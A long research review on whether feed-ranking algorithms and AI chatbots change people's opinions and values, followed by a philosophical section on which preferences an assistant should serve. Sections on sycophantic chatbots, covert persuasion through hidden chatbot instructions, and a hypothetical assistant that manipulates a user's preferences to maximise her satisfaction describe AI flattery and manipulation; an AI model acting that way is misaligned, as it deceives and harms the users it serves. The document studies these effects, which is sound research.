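A feed can show people posts they would rather not see without changing what they want. To find out whether it also changes them, researchers have to alter the feed and question users afterwards. The largest experiments of this kind changed what people saw but found no measurable change in their political attitudes. A later experiment on X found a change, but only when the researchers switched the ranking on.

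### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Meta worked with outside academics on a series of experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the US presidential election of November 2020. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, gave some consenting users a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, for three months and left others with the usual ranking. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They spent more time on TikTok and YouTube, according to Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*.

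The chronological feed also changed what people saw. On Facebook, the share of content from sources designated as untrustworthy rose by more than two-thirds, while uncivil content fell by almost half. Like-minded sources supplied 48.1% of the content instead of 53.7%. But the chronological feed did not significantly affect people's political knowledge, how far apart they stood on the issues, or how much they disliked the other party (affective polarisation).

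Some of these changes may have cancelled each other out. If both insults and falsehoods make people dislike the other party, a feed with fewer insults and more falsehoods might leave their feelings unchanged. Other experiments in the project avoided much of this problem by changing one part of the feed at a time. One removed reshared posts, which left people with less political news and less content from untrustworthy sources. Another reduced content from like-minded sources by about a third. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* describes an experiment that removed political ads for randomly chosen groups among about 63,000 users. None of these three changes had a detectable effect on polarisation.

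The newest result is similar. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) tested a cut of about 70% in people's exposure to accounts and websites that repeatedly published misinformation. It found no measurable effects, even among people who had previously seen a lot of this content.

### What the Meta experiments could have missed

An experiment that finds no measurable effect can still have missed one that matters. In a blog post on three of the Meta experiments, Cunningham (2023) calculates that they rule out effects on affective polarisation larger than about 0.03 standard deviations after roughly six weeks. Affective polarisation in the United States rose by about 1.1 standard deviations over some 40 years, or just under 0.03 a year. The experiments could therefore have missed an effect as large as a typical year's increase,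 produced in only six weeks.

Each experiment also changed a person's feed only for a short time, and did not change the feeds of their friends and family. Cunningham's rough guess is that the total effect of social media on society is 10 or 20 times what such experiments would measure. An undetected effect of 0.03 could then mean a total effect of 0.3 to 0.6. At its usual pace, polarisation grows by about 0.4 in 15 years. On these figures, social media could have caused all of the recent rise in polarisation without the experiments detecting it.

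Cunningham nevertheless doubts that it did. Polarisation had been rising for 20 years before social media existed, and between 1996 and 2012 it rose most among the groups least likely to be online. Many other countries have had no similar increase. Americans also get a large share of their partisan news from cable television and talk radio.

Another criticism is that Guess and colleagues compared the chronological feed with a control group whose ranked feed was unusually clean. Their study did not report the 63 temporary "break-glass" measures that Meta introduced around the election to calm its platforms. Under one of these, according to Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's “Break Glass” Measures*, a post lost 60% of its distribution if Meta's software was 60% confident that it was hate speech. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer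 and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% during this period. The journal *Science*, which published Guess and colleagues' study, later warned in an editorial that the measures may have swayed the study's conclusions, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

This criticism probably matters more for the finding about untrustworthy content than for the finding about attitudes. The measures began to show in the data in early November, about six weeks after participants' feeds were altered. According to Cunningham, participants answered the questions about the two parties around that time, on average. But Meta has not published the dates of most of the measures, so we can't be sure how much they overlapped with the study.

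A different weakness of the 2026 experiment is that it removed very few posts. UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), an article by the misinformation researcher Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, puts the number removed at about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day. Posts counted as untrustworthy only if fact-checkers had already caught their source more than once, so misleading posts from other sources stayed in the feed.

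Some evidence on the effects of changing everyone's feed at once comes from early 2018, when Facebook gave more weight to shares and reactions. *Ranking for Engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2025) models such a change. In the model, each click adds 1 to an item's popularity and each like or share adds a further amount, η. People with extreme views are more likely to like and share, so raising η moves extreme items up the ranking, where more people click on them.

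Germano and colleagues then used surveys from Italy and the United States to compare people who relied on the internet, and Facebook in particular, for political information with people who did not. After the 2018 change, the first group became more likely to report extreme positions, and its affective polarisation grew relative to the second group's. The effect on extremism may have taken time to appear, which would help explain why shorter experiments missed it. However, the groups were not randomly assigned, so something else that affected internet users in those years could have caused the differences.

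### Switching X's ranking on and off

In 2023 X let its users choose between the ranked "For You" feed and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that used this choice and was run without the company's help. The polling firm YouGov recruited Americans who said they used X at least several times a month. About 76% started on the ranked feed, the default, and 24% had chosen the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and paid them a few dollars to stay on it. After about seven weeks, 4,965 people completed a final survey, and 85% of them said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

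The researchers compared people who switched to the other feed with people who stayed, separately for those who started on the chronological feed and those who started on the ranked feed. The table gives the differences in percentage points.

| Outcome | Switching the ranking on (up to 1,206 people) | Switching the ranking off (up to 3,759 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Used X no less than before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
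| Prioritised issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Switching the ranking on had no statistically significant effect on which party people identified with or on affective polarisation, but all its other effects are significant. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, it moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching the ranking off had no significant effects, and moved people by only 0.02 standard deviations on the same index.

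Compared with the chronological feed, the ranked feed contained about 20% more conservative posts, 3% more liberal posts and 27% more posts from political activists. Posts from news organisations were 58% less common. People who switched to the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative activists, but not liberal ones.

Gauthier and colleagues think switching the ranking off did nothing because people keep following accounts they found through the ranked feed. Suppose the ranked feed shows Ruth a post by an activist she has never heard of, and she follows him. If she later returns to the chronological feed, she will still see his posts, because that feed shows her everyone she follows. A person who has used the ranked feed for years may follow many such accounts. To test the idea, the researchers collected the posts that each person would see on the chronological feed, whichever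 feed they were using. The chronological feeds of people who had switched to the ranked feed contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched.

The same mechanism could account for the Meta results, since Guess and colleagues changed the order of the posts people saw but not their friends or the pages they followed. Gauthier and colleagues add that cutting people off from a platform altogether does seem to have political effects, citing an experiment in which giving up Facebook for a month in 2018 reduced an index of polarisation. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because Cunningham found that the effect was half as large and no longer statistically significant when the index left out a question about how often people had seen news that helped them understand each party's point of view.

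Nature Asia reported that the change outlasted a return to the chronological feed. That is a plausible inference from two different groups of people, but the X experiment didn't test it directly, because nobody in it switched the ranking on and later off again.

### How far to trust the X result

The people who switched the ranking on had earlier made an effort to avoid it. They were slightly older than the others, better educated and more likely to use X for news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to resemble each other on such characteristics and got similar results. But people who choose a chronological feed may also care more about controlling what they read and may react more strongly when they lose that control. The difference between the two columns of the table could therefore partly reflect who was in each group.

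The sample is also small for effects of this size. With about 1,200 people and this much variation in their answers, the experiment had a good chance of detecting an effect on the index only if the true effect was about 0.12 or more. An experiment like this will usually miss a smaller effect, and will mostly detect one when chance has made it look bigger. The direction of the result is therefore more certain than its size. For the question about the Trump investigations, for example, the plausible range runs from 0.8 to 10.2 points.

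The result on policy priorities is evidence of a preference shift, since it means some people began to rank issues such as crime or immigration above others. The answers about Trump and Zelensky are harder to classify. A person may think less of Zelensky because the new feed showed them different facts about him, while wanting the same outcome for Ukraine as before. None of the outcomes measured broad values such as security or honesty, and party loyalty, the most deeply rooted attitude in the survey, did not change.

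The shift also occurred mostly among Republicans and independents. Democrats' views hardly changed, although the ranking raised the conservative share of the political posts they saw from 5.4% to 9.3%. For the other participants, that share rose only from 52.4% to 54.2%. The sample is too small to be sure that the two groups' views responded differently, but the result suggests that the feed mainly moved people already open to its message.

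It is also unclear how much of the conservative tilt came from optimising for engagement. Gauthier and colleagues write that their results depend on the preferences of the platform's owner, and Elon Musk had bought the company more than six months before the experiment. But posts in the ranked feed had nearly five times as many likes on average as posts in the chronological one, and an earlier study found that Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing content before Musk owned it. If the tilt was the owner's choice, the experiment shows that a ranked feed can change opinions but provides little evidence about feeds that optimise only for engagement.

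### Moving hostile posts up and down

Switching to a ranked feed changes many things at once, including how much entertainment people see. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed only one kind of content. Their browser extension sent people's X feeds to a language model, which scored each political post on eight features, such as hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices. Posts with at least four of these features made up about 11% of what people saw. *Science* published the experiment in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

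The study ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, and 1,256 people completed it. After three days with unchanged feeds, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed for some people and added more of them for others, while control groups kept their normal feeds. The day after the study ended, people who had seen fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.11 degrees warmer on a scale from 0 to 100 than their control group did. People who had seen more rated it 2.48 degrees colder than theirs did. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to at least three years of the long-term rise in American polarisation.

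One week of altered posts thus appears to have had a larger effect than any the Meta experiments could have missed over six weeks. But the estimates are imprecise. The plausible range for the first effect is 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so it might equal only a few months of the long-term trend. Nobody measured people's feelings again later, so a change "worth three years" of that trend may not have lasted three years. Hostile posts also made people angrier and sadder while they scrolled, but these effects were not significant in the final survey.

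Gauthier and colleagues found no change in affective polarisation on the same platform, but the two results are compatible. Piccardi and colleagues targeted the posts most likely to affect polarisation and recruited only Democrats and Republicans whose feeds contained a reasonable amount of politics. Gauthier and colleagues included independents and people who saw little politics, and they left the choice of posts to X. Milli and colleagues found that X's usual ranking favoured posts hostile to the other side, so it may still make people feel somewhat colder towards their opponents.

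Piccardi and colleagues asked participants about their personal values before the experiment but not after it, so the study can't show whether the feed affected their values as well as their feelings.

### YouTube

Studies of YouTube have found little support for Russell's prediction that recommenders would push people towards political extremes. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran experiments on "filter bubbles", in which a recommender mostly offers people views like their own, and found little short-term effect on polarisation.

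Other researchers have examined the recommendations themselves. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes Ledwich and Zaitsev's study of 800 political channels, which found that YouTube directed viewers towards mainstream and politically neutral channels instead of extreme ones. But another study in the survey found filter bubbles, which were most pronounced for right-leaning users. Such studies show where the recommendations lead, but not whether viewers change their minds. A recommender that favours popular mainstream videos could also shift people's preferences towards the mainstream.

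### Which experiment would decide between the three positions?

People who see AI as an amplifier can cite most of these results. Large changes to Facebook and Instagram feeds didn't change attitudes, and seven weeks of X's ranking mostly shifted people who already leaned in the direction it favoured. But they can't claim that ranking never changes preferences, because it changed which policies people considered most important.

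That result supports the view that feeds change people, but it gives less support to Russell's explanation that training rewards feeds for changing them. People used X more after switching to the ranked feed, but perhaps only because its posts were more engaging. The experiment can't show whether their new opinions also contributed to the increase. X's formula predicts immediate reactions, so the change in opinion may have been a side effect.

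Opinions stayed the same when users stopped seeing the ranked feed. This could be a sign of lock-in, but it is just as compatible with the feed never having changed long-standing users' opinions. Even if it had, people can quickly unfollow accounts, and seven weeks is a short time for opinions to revert.

A years-long experiment with new users would avoid this problem, because they don't yet follow anyone and the platform's ranking hasn't influenced them. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) similarly proposes requiring existing platforms to exempt a group of users from design changes for 12 months or more. Researchers could assign whole towns or universities to the same feed to capture how friends influence one another. They would need a public record of every change to the ranking, so that nobody discovers years later that the control group didn't have the usual feed. They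 would also have to ask the same questions about values before, during and after the experiment.

Such an experiment would need about 17,000 people in each group to reliably detect an effect of 0.03 standard deviations if people were assigned individually, and more if whole towns were. Adjusting for people's earlier answers would reduce these numbers. The Meta experiments show that a platform can recruit on this scale, although in the experiment on reshared posts only 1.3% of the people who saw the invitation agreed to take part.

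After a few years, the researchers could switch some people back to a chronological feed and, for some of them, clear the list of accounts they follow. If Gauthier and colleagues are right about the mechanism, people whose lists are cleared should return towards the control group's opinions faster than people who keep theirs. If training rewards systems for changing people, a ranking trained on long-term use should move people further towards whatever keeps them coming back than one trained on the next click. On the amplifier view, values should differ little between any of the groups.

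To test for lock-in, researchers would need another randomly chosen group that used no feed for years. They could then check whether that group's values responded more to new events and arguments than the values of people who used feeds.

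## Do conversations with AI change people's values?

A feed can influence Ruth only through the posts it selects, but a chatbot can write its own arguments and answer her objections. Some researchers have instructed chatbots to change people's minds, which indicates what a company or a campaign could do if it tried. Others have given people chatbots without such instructions and looked for unintended changes.

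The experiments also differ in how deep a change they could detect. A change of opinion about one policy is shallower than a change in how much someone values fairness or success. Most of the experiments measured only opinions, judgments of particular cases, or preferences about AI.

### Moving moral judgments

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, recruited 53 young adults in Hong Kong. They rated eight acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating, they talked with a chatbot for five minutes. In four of the chats, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to change the rating without saying so. In the other four, it discussed something harmless, such as cats and dogs. Participants then rated the act again, and 47 of them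 rated the acts once more about two weeks later.

The chatbot tried to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5. When it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 immediately after the chat and was 6.81 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, which it did with only 26 of the 47 people, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67. The average for the acts it had not discussed hardly changed.

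Because the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, chance could have produced some of the same movement. A rating reflects mood and carelessness as well as opinion, so someone who gives an act an unusually harsh 8 will probably give it a milder score next time, even if nobody has argued with her. An unusually low score will probably rise. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The main comparison doesn't remove it, because the control average combines high ratings that fall with low ratings that rise, and these changes can offset each other.

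Teng and colleagues address this by splitting the control ratings into those that started above 5 and those that started below. Neither group changed significantly over the five minutes, but the ratings the chatbot had argued about did. The immediate effect therefore looks real, although the effect for leniency was only just significant (p = 0.045).

The two-week result is less certain. By then, control ratings that started high had also fallen without any persuasion, and those that started low had risen slightly. The researchers stress that the ratings the chatbot had changed stayed changed. But the difference between the two sets of ratings measures the chatbot's lasting effect, and that difference shrinks if the control ratings drift in the same direction. A direct test would compare the change from the first rating to the last in both sets, which their analysis doesn't do.

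It is also unclear whether anyone's values changed. The researchers told the chatbot to argue for leniency by raising points such as the pressure someone was under or whether the harm could be undone. A participant could accept that the manager was under pressure and still care about fairness as much as before. Participants' views on how much punishment people deserved changed less consistently.

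### Persuasion about politics

In a larger experiment on political opinions, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people how far they agreed with a British policy proposal, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The AI systems raised agreement by about 13 points compared with a chat about something non-political, while elite debaters, including four world champions, raised it by 8.3 points.

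The AI systems were more persuasive than the debaters because they wrote more. When the researchers made the systems write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the systems were no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against them. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

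Most of the effect later disappeared. The researchers contacted participants again after 5 to 10 months, and 2,782 rated the policies again. Among these people, the AI systems' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In a separate experiment, an AI system persuaded people to give far more of a £1 bonus to charity than professional canvassers did. When the researchers offered a new chance to donate about four and a half months later, neither the AI system nor the canvassers had a detectable effect.

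Researchers paid the people in these conversations to discuss a set topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary use. They built their own chatbot, gave American voters four weeks to get used to it, and then randomly divided 3,160 of them into groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The other groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of these groups also had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

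Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved it by 0.36. These effects amount to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively, in a hypothetical vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month.

One reason for the difference is that the covert chatbot seldom had an opening to bring up basic income. The researchers chose a subject related to jobs and money, and later added economic news and suggested questions to the app, but 40% of its users still never saw basic income mentioned. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because people whose habits gave the chatbot the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those who gave it the fewest, yet changed their minds no more. The chatbot's remarks were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation on basic income, compared with 212 for the open chatbot.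 Even so, its users found it slightly more biased than other users found theirs, and were less willing to keep using it.

The comparison between 1 point and 21 exaggerates the long-run difference, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterwards. If it faded as much as the effects in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, only about 0.05 standard deviations would remain after several months, not much more than the covert effect. Velez and colleagues also relied on instructions alone, whereas a company could train a chatbot to be more persuasive or tilt its answers on many subjects at once, although outsiders would then have more chances to notice.

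### Chatbots as thinking partners

A chatbot that tries to stay neutral still has to choose which considerations to mention and how much to say about each. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested whether these choices affect people's values. They gave 200 American adults three real dilemmas from an online advice forum, one at a time. Each dilemma set someone's own interests against what others needed or expected from them. In one, a 23-year-old wants to move out, but his family depends on him to pay half the rent and provide much of the care for a younger sibling with a learning disability.

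Participants wrote advice on each dilemma and then answered a questionnaire about their own values. Before giving advice on the second dilemma, 150 of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers had told the chatbots to help people think without recommending anything or arguing for any value. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations instead.

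The questionnaire describes people with various goals and asks how similar the respondent is to each, from 1 to 6. The main score is

personal focus = average rating of 7 personal items − average rating of 10 social items

The personal items cover goals such as independence, pleasure and success, and the social items cover goals such as security, tradition and care for others. Every group began slightly below zero, leaning towards the social side. After the conversations, the three chatbot groups' scores rose by 0.31 to 0.43 points more than those of the control group, which had read the summary (d = 0.37 to 0.51), and all three moved to the personal side. On the next dilemma, which involved no AI, their differences from the control group ranged from −0.06 to 0.08, and none was statistically significant.

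The immediate effect was about as large as those in earlier experiments designed to change people's values. It came mainly from higher ratings for self-enhancement goals such as success and power. Ratings of care for others fell only slightly.

Rahman and colleagues explain the quick reversal by distinguishing a person's lasting ranking of values, which usually changes over years, from the values that are active while they make a decision. The conversations seem to have affected only the active values. That could still matter, because a decision can outlast the state of mind that led to it. If Ruth asks a chatbot to help her think about a job in another city and accepts the offer straight away, she may live there for years. We can't tell from the experiment how often this might happen, because the researchers didn't score whether participants' advice became more self-interested.

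We also don't know why all three chatbots moved people in the same direction. Rahman and colleagues suspect that commercial models all lean towards the values of rich Western countries, which put more weight on autonomy and achievement. Studies of the models' answers have found this leaning, but this experiment did not test whether it caused the shift. The conversations also took about four minutes longer than reading the summary, so extra time to think may have contributed. No group discussed the dilemmas with a human, who might also have asked what the 23-year-old wanted for himself.

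### Preferences for AI itself

Ordinary conversations have had clearer effects on a narrower preference, whom people want to confide in. In two experiments reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), 944 people said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other. After a five-minute conversation, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger. This difference appeared both among people who had originally wanted an AI and among those who had wanted a human.

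The researchers also ran a longer study with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned people to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice. Before and after the month, participants said whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI and, separately, with a human, so they could say yes to both.

| Daily topic | Would choose an AI | Would choose a human |
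|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Free choice | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Across all three groups, the share choosing an AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. People who kept to non-personal topics hardly changed, so daily chatbot use alone was not enough to cause the shift.

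The groups differed before the first conversation by more than random assignment would usually produce. Dropout may be the reason, because fewer than half of the 2,539 people who enrolled reached the final analysis. Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's initial preferences and still found the difference between topics. They asked people what they would choose but did not observe whom those people actually turned to.

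In *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether a chatbot affects people more when it knows more about them. They had 992 people discuss relationship problems with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version remembered earlier conversations, another had a profile based on a survey, and a third had no personal information. People felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed, but personalisation had no detectable effect on how close they felt. On average, participants also became more accepting of people seeking advice, care and friendship from chatbots.

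Personalisation did affect how comfortable people felt asking other humans for advice. Users of the version without personal information and the version with a memory became less comfortable, while users of the survey-based version did not. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot working from a file of facts seems more like a machine, and so less like a replacement for a friend. Every group used a chatbot, so some of the changes over the five days could come from answering the same questions again or from spending that time thinking about relationship problems.

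A supporter of the amplifier view could say that these people simply learned what chatbots are like. Shi and colleagues' five-minute experiments support this. After talking to an AI, people who had wanted a human came to rate AI's emotional support as highly as people who had wanted an AI rated it at the start. In Stigler and Becker's terms, their taste for support may have stayed the same while their beliefs about where to get it changed.

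### Sycophantic chatbots

Learning about the product explains less of what sycophantic chatbots do. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. Most of them had 12 conversations with a chatbot that affirmed their views, stayed neutral or challenged them, while a control group used no chatbot. The researchers chose topics in which people might be about to act unwisely, such as ending a friendship or neglecting their sleep.

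People still preferred to ask friends and family for advice, but on a seven-point scale, this preference was 0.37 points weaker among users of the sycophantic chatbot than among users of the neutral one (d = 0.19). Users of the sycophantic chatbot were also less satisfied with their real-life social interactions (5.51 points against 5.70, d = 0.20), although they spent just as much time with other people.

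The researchers think the sycophantic chatbot changed what people compared their friends with. Its users felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, with a gap of 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 for users of the neutral chatbot. In a separate experiment with 592 people, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made people expect that a friend, partner or relative would take more effort to understand them (d = 0.18). Nothing suggests that their friends had become worse listeners. The change affects how satisfied people are with their friends even if their underlying tastes are stable, much as someone might think less of their own cooking after a good restaurant meal.

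Sycophancy may also strengthen opinions people already hold. Ibrahim and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which one conversation with a sycophantic AI left people with more extreme political views, or less willing to consider their own part in a conflict. But in their own additional experiment with 1,099 people, users of a sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person in a conflict more than users of a neutral chatbot did.

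Users often choose sycophantic chatbots. After trying all three kinds of chatbot, 54.6% of 500 people most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. This helps to explain why training on users' approval can make chatbots sycophantic, as probably happened with GPT-4o. The three-week trial suggests that sycophancy also makes people more inclined to ask a chatbot next time. If so, training for return visits would reward sycophancy, just as it would reward the growing demand for AI companionship that Gausen described.

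### Do small effects add up?

Most of these effects are small, but Teng and colleagues and Ibrahim and colleagues both warn that small effects can accumulate because so many people use chatbots. But having more users doesn't increase the average change, which is still 0.03 standard deviations if a billion people each move by that amount.

A small average change can have big consequences across a large audience. Velez and colleagues point out that an effect like theirs could decide a close election. A small shift can also greatly increase the number of people at the extremes. Suppose the wish to confide in AI instead of people follows a bell curve, and the 2.3% of people more than two standard deviations above the average have stopped asking humans for advice. If everyone moved up by 0.2 standard deviations, roughly the effect of the sycophantic chatbot, this share would rise to 3.6%, or about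 13 million more people among a billion users.

Changes in individual users add up only if they go in the same direction. Rival campaigns with equally persuasive chatbots would partly cancel each other out. Sycophancy would push people with opposite opinions further apart, which could leave the average opinion unchanged. The shift towards personal focus had a common direction but disappeared by the next task. The movement towards confiding in AI is the best candidate for a change that adds up across users, since it appeared in several experiments and lasted at least until the end of each trial.

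Whether effects build up within one person depends on how much of each survives until the next conversation. If every conversation adds a shift of s, and a share k of the total remains by the time of the next one, the total levels off at

s / (1 − k)

If each conversation adds a shift of 2 points, the total levels off at 4 points when half of it remains by the next conversation, and at 20 when nine-tenths remains. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, the fraction remaining (k) was close to zero even from one task to the next, so repeated conversations would produce the same brief shift each time. Shifts in opinion fade more slowly. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues told their chatbot to speak well of social media. The effect on users' opinions was 0.168 standard deviations at first and 0.101 three weeks later. If it faded by the same proportion each week, weekly conversations like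 these would eventually produce more than six times the effect of one.

That calculation assumes that the twentieth conversation persuades as well as the first, which is doubtful, because people will have heard the arguments before and may have noticed the bias. Velez and colleagues surveyed people weekly during eight weeks of covert argument and found no clear growth in the effect. But their chatbot mentioned basic income to the average user only two or three times, so they could have missed an effect of more frequent mentions. People's feelings about chatbots did change with repeated use. They felt closer to the chatbot over the five days of Akbulut and colleagues' study, and better understood by the one in Ibrahim and colleagues' study over three weeks.

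There is less evidence that changes in broad values accumulate. Rahman and colleagues measured these values directly, but only within a single session. The longer trials tracked opinions about basic income, views of chatbots and satisfaction with other people, so they could have missed a slow change in how much someone values success or tradition. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, argue for combining values questionnaires with conversation records over long periods, because single-session tests miss gradual changes. They also warn that people who know they are being recorded may use a chatbot differently.

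Most evidence that persuasion fades comes from people who had one conversation and then went months without another like it. But someone who asks a chatbot about her problems every evening renews its influence before the effect of the last conversation has worn off, and her preference for confiding in it may last as long as she keeps using it. To find out whether that preference would last longer, researchers would have to question the people in these trials again months after they stopped using the chatbot.

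## Which preferences should an AI system serve?

Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. She later tells it to ignore those instructions and order her fast food. Carroll and colleagues use this case to show that "align AI with human preferences" is an incomplete instruction, because both requests express Alice's preferences and the assistant can't carry out both.

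The case gets harder if the assistant has influenced Alice. Suppose its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly, enjoying it and approving of how the assistant treated her, although she would have been horrified by this outcome when she made the first request.

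### Present choices and informed preferences

The simplest rule is to obey the latest request. This keeps Alice in charge, and she can easily check whether the assistant has done what she said. But it also means she can never commit herself in advance, as her first request was meant to do.

People also ask for the wrong thing because they are mistaken about the facts. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) describes Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and hands him box A has done what he asked but hasn't helped him.

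The economist John Harsanyi dealt with such cases by distinguishing the preferences people show from their true preferences, which he defined as those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a suitable state of mind for choosing. On this account, Fred truly prefers box B, and an AI system should give it to him.

Appealing to informed preferences doesn't settle every conflict, because people can change their minds without having made a mistake. Perhaps Alice knew the medical facts both times and came to care more about enjoying her meals than about living to ninety. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this genuine value change, and point out that the new preferences are no more informed or rational than the old ones.

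An AI system would also have to work out which choices are mistakes. If it assumes that people choose well, it may conclude that a weak chess player is trying to lose. Researchers have tried to make systems learn people's biases along with their preferences, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that behaviour alone can't separate the two. The same choices could come from someone pursuing their goals fairly well or from someone working against them, and favouring the simpler explanation doesn't rule out the perverse one. In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that anyone who corrects preferences has to use standards from outside those preferences. For example, we can't tell from a list of preferences how much information counts as "full".

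### Preferences about preferences

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt suggested in 1971 that people can side with one of their conflicting desires against another. His best-known example is an addict who craves a drug but wants the craving not to determine what he does. If Alice orders a burger but wishes she didn't want it, that wish is a second-order preference, and it supports her first request. If she no longer minds wanting the burger, this standard gives the assistant no reason to refuse her order.

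The philosopher Gary Watson objected that second-order preferences are just more preferences, so it is unclear why they should take priority over first-order ones. They can also be mistaken. A gay man who grew up believing that homosexuality is a sin may wish he weren't attracted to men, and an AI system that helped him suppress his desires would probably harm him.

An assistant can also influence second-order preferences. If it soothes Alice's worries thoroughly enough, she will stop wanting to eat well and stop wishing that she wanted to. As Carroll and colleagues acknowledge, the dynamic-reward model can represent second-order preferences only indirectly. Its reward functions score the AI's actions rather than the change from one set of preferences to another.

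### The advice of a better-informed self

In 1986 the philosopher Peter Railton proposed asking what a fully informed version of a person would want their actual self to want. He gave the example of Lonnie, a traveller with an upset stomach who craves milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want him to choose clear liquids instead.

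Treating the informed self as an adviser avoids a problem with copying its preferences. A fully informed Alice would not need a book on nutrition, since she would already know what was in it, but she might still want the real Alice to read one.

The philosopher David Sobel argued in 1994 that no such adviser could know enough. To compare all the lives Alice could lead, the adviser would need to know what each is like from the inside, and living some of them depends on not knowing about the others. One of his examples was an Amish person unaware of other ways of living. Someone who remembers many other lives can't fully recover that person's point of view. If the adviser tried the lives one after another, each might also change how the next one felt, so the verdict could depend on the order.

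Sobel's objection matters little for Lonnie, who wants to feel better and is mistaken only about how to do so. An AI system could often correct that kind of mistake. It would have much more trouble saying whether Alice should prefer a longer life or a more enjoyable one.

### Earlier and later selves

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes a young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman who will one day inherit large estates. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he fears that his ideals will fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he begs her to, and asks her to regard any later self who begs her as someone else.

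If he does change his mind in middle age, his wife is in much the same position as Alice's assistant. She betrays the young man who trusted her if she agrees to revoke the document, but if she refuses, she gives away a living man's property against his will, on the instructions of someone who, by his own account, no longer exists.

It would be strange to let people's earlier preferences always override their later ones. Few people would say that Parfit's would-be poet has to write poems at sixty because he wanted to at twenty.

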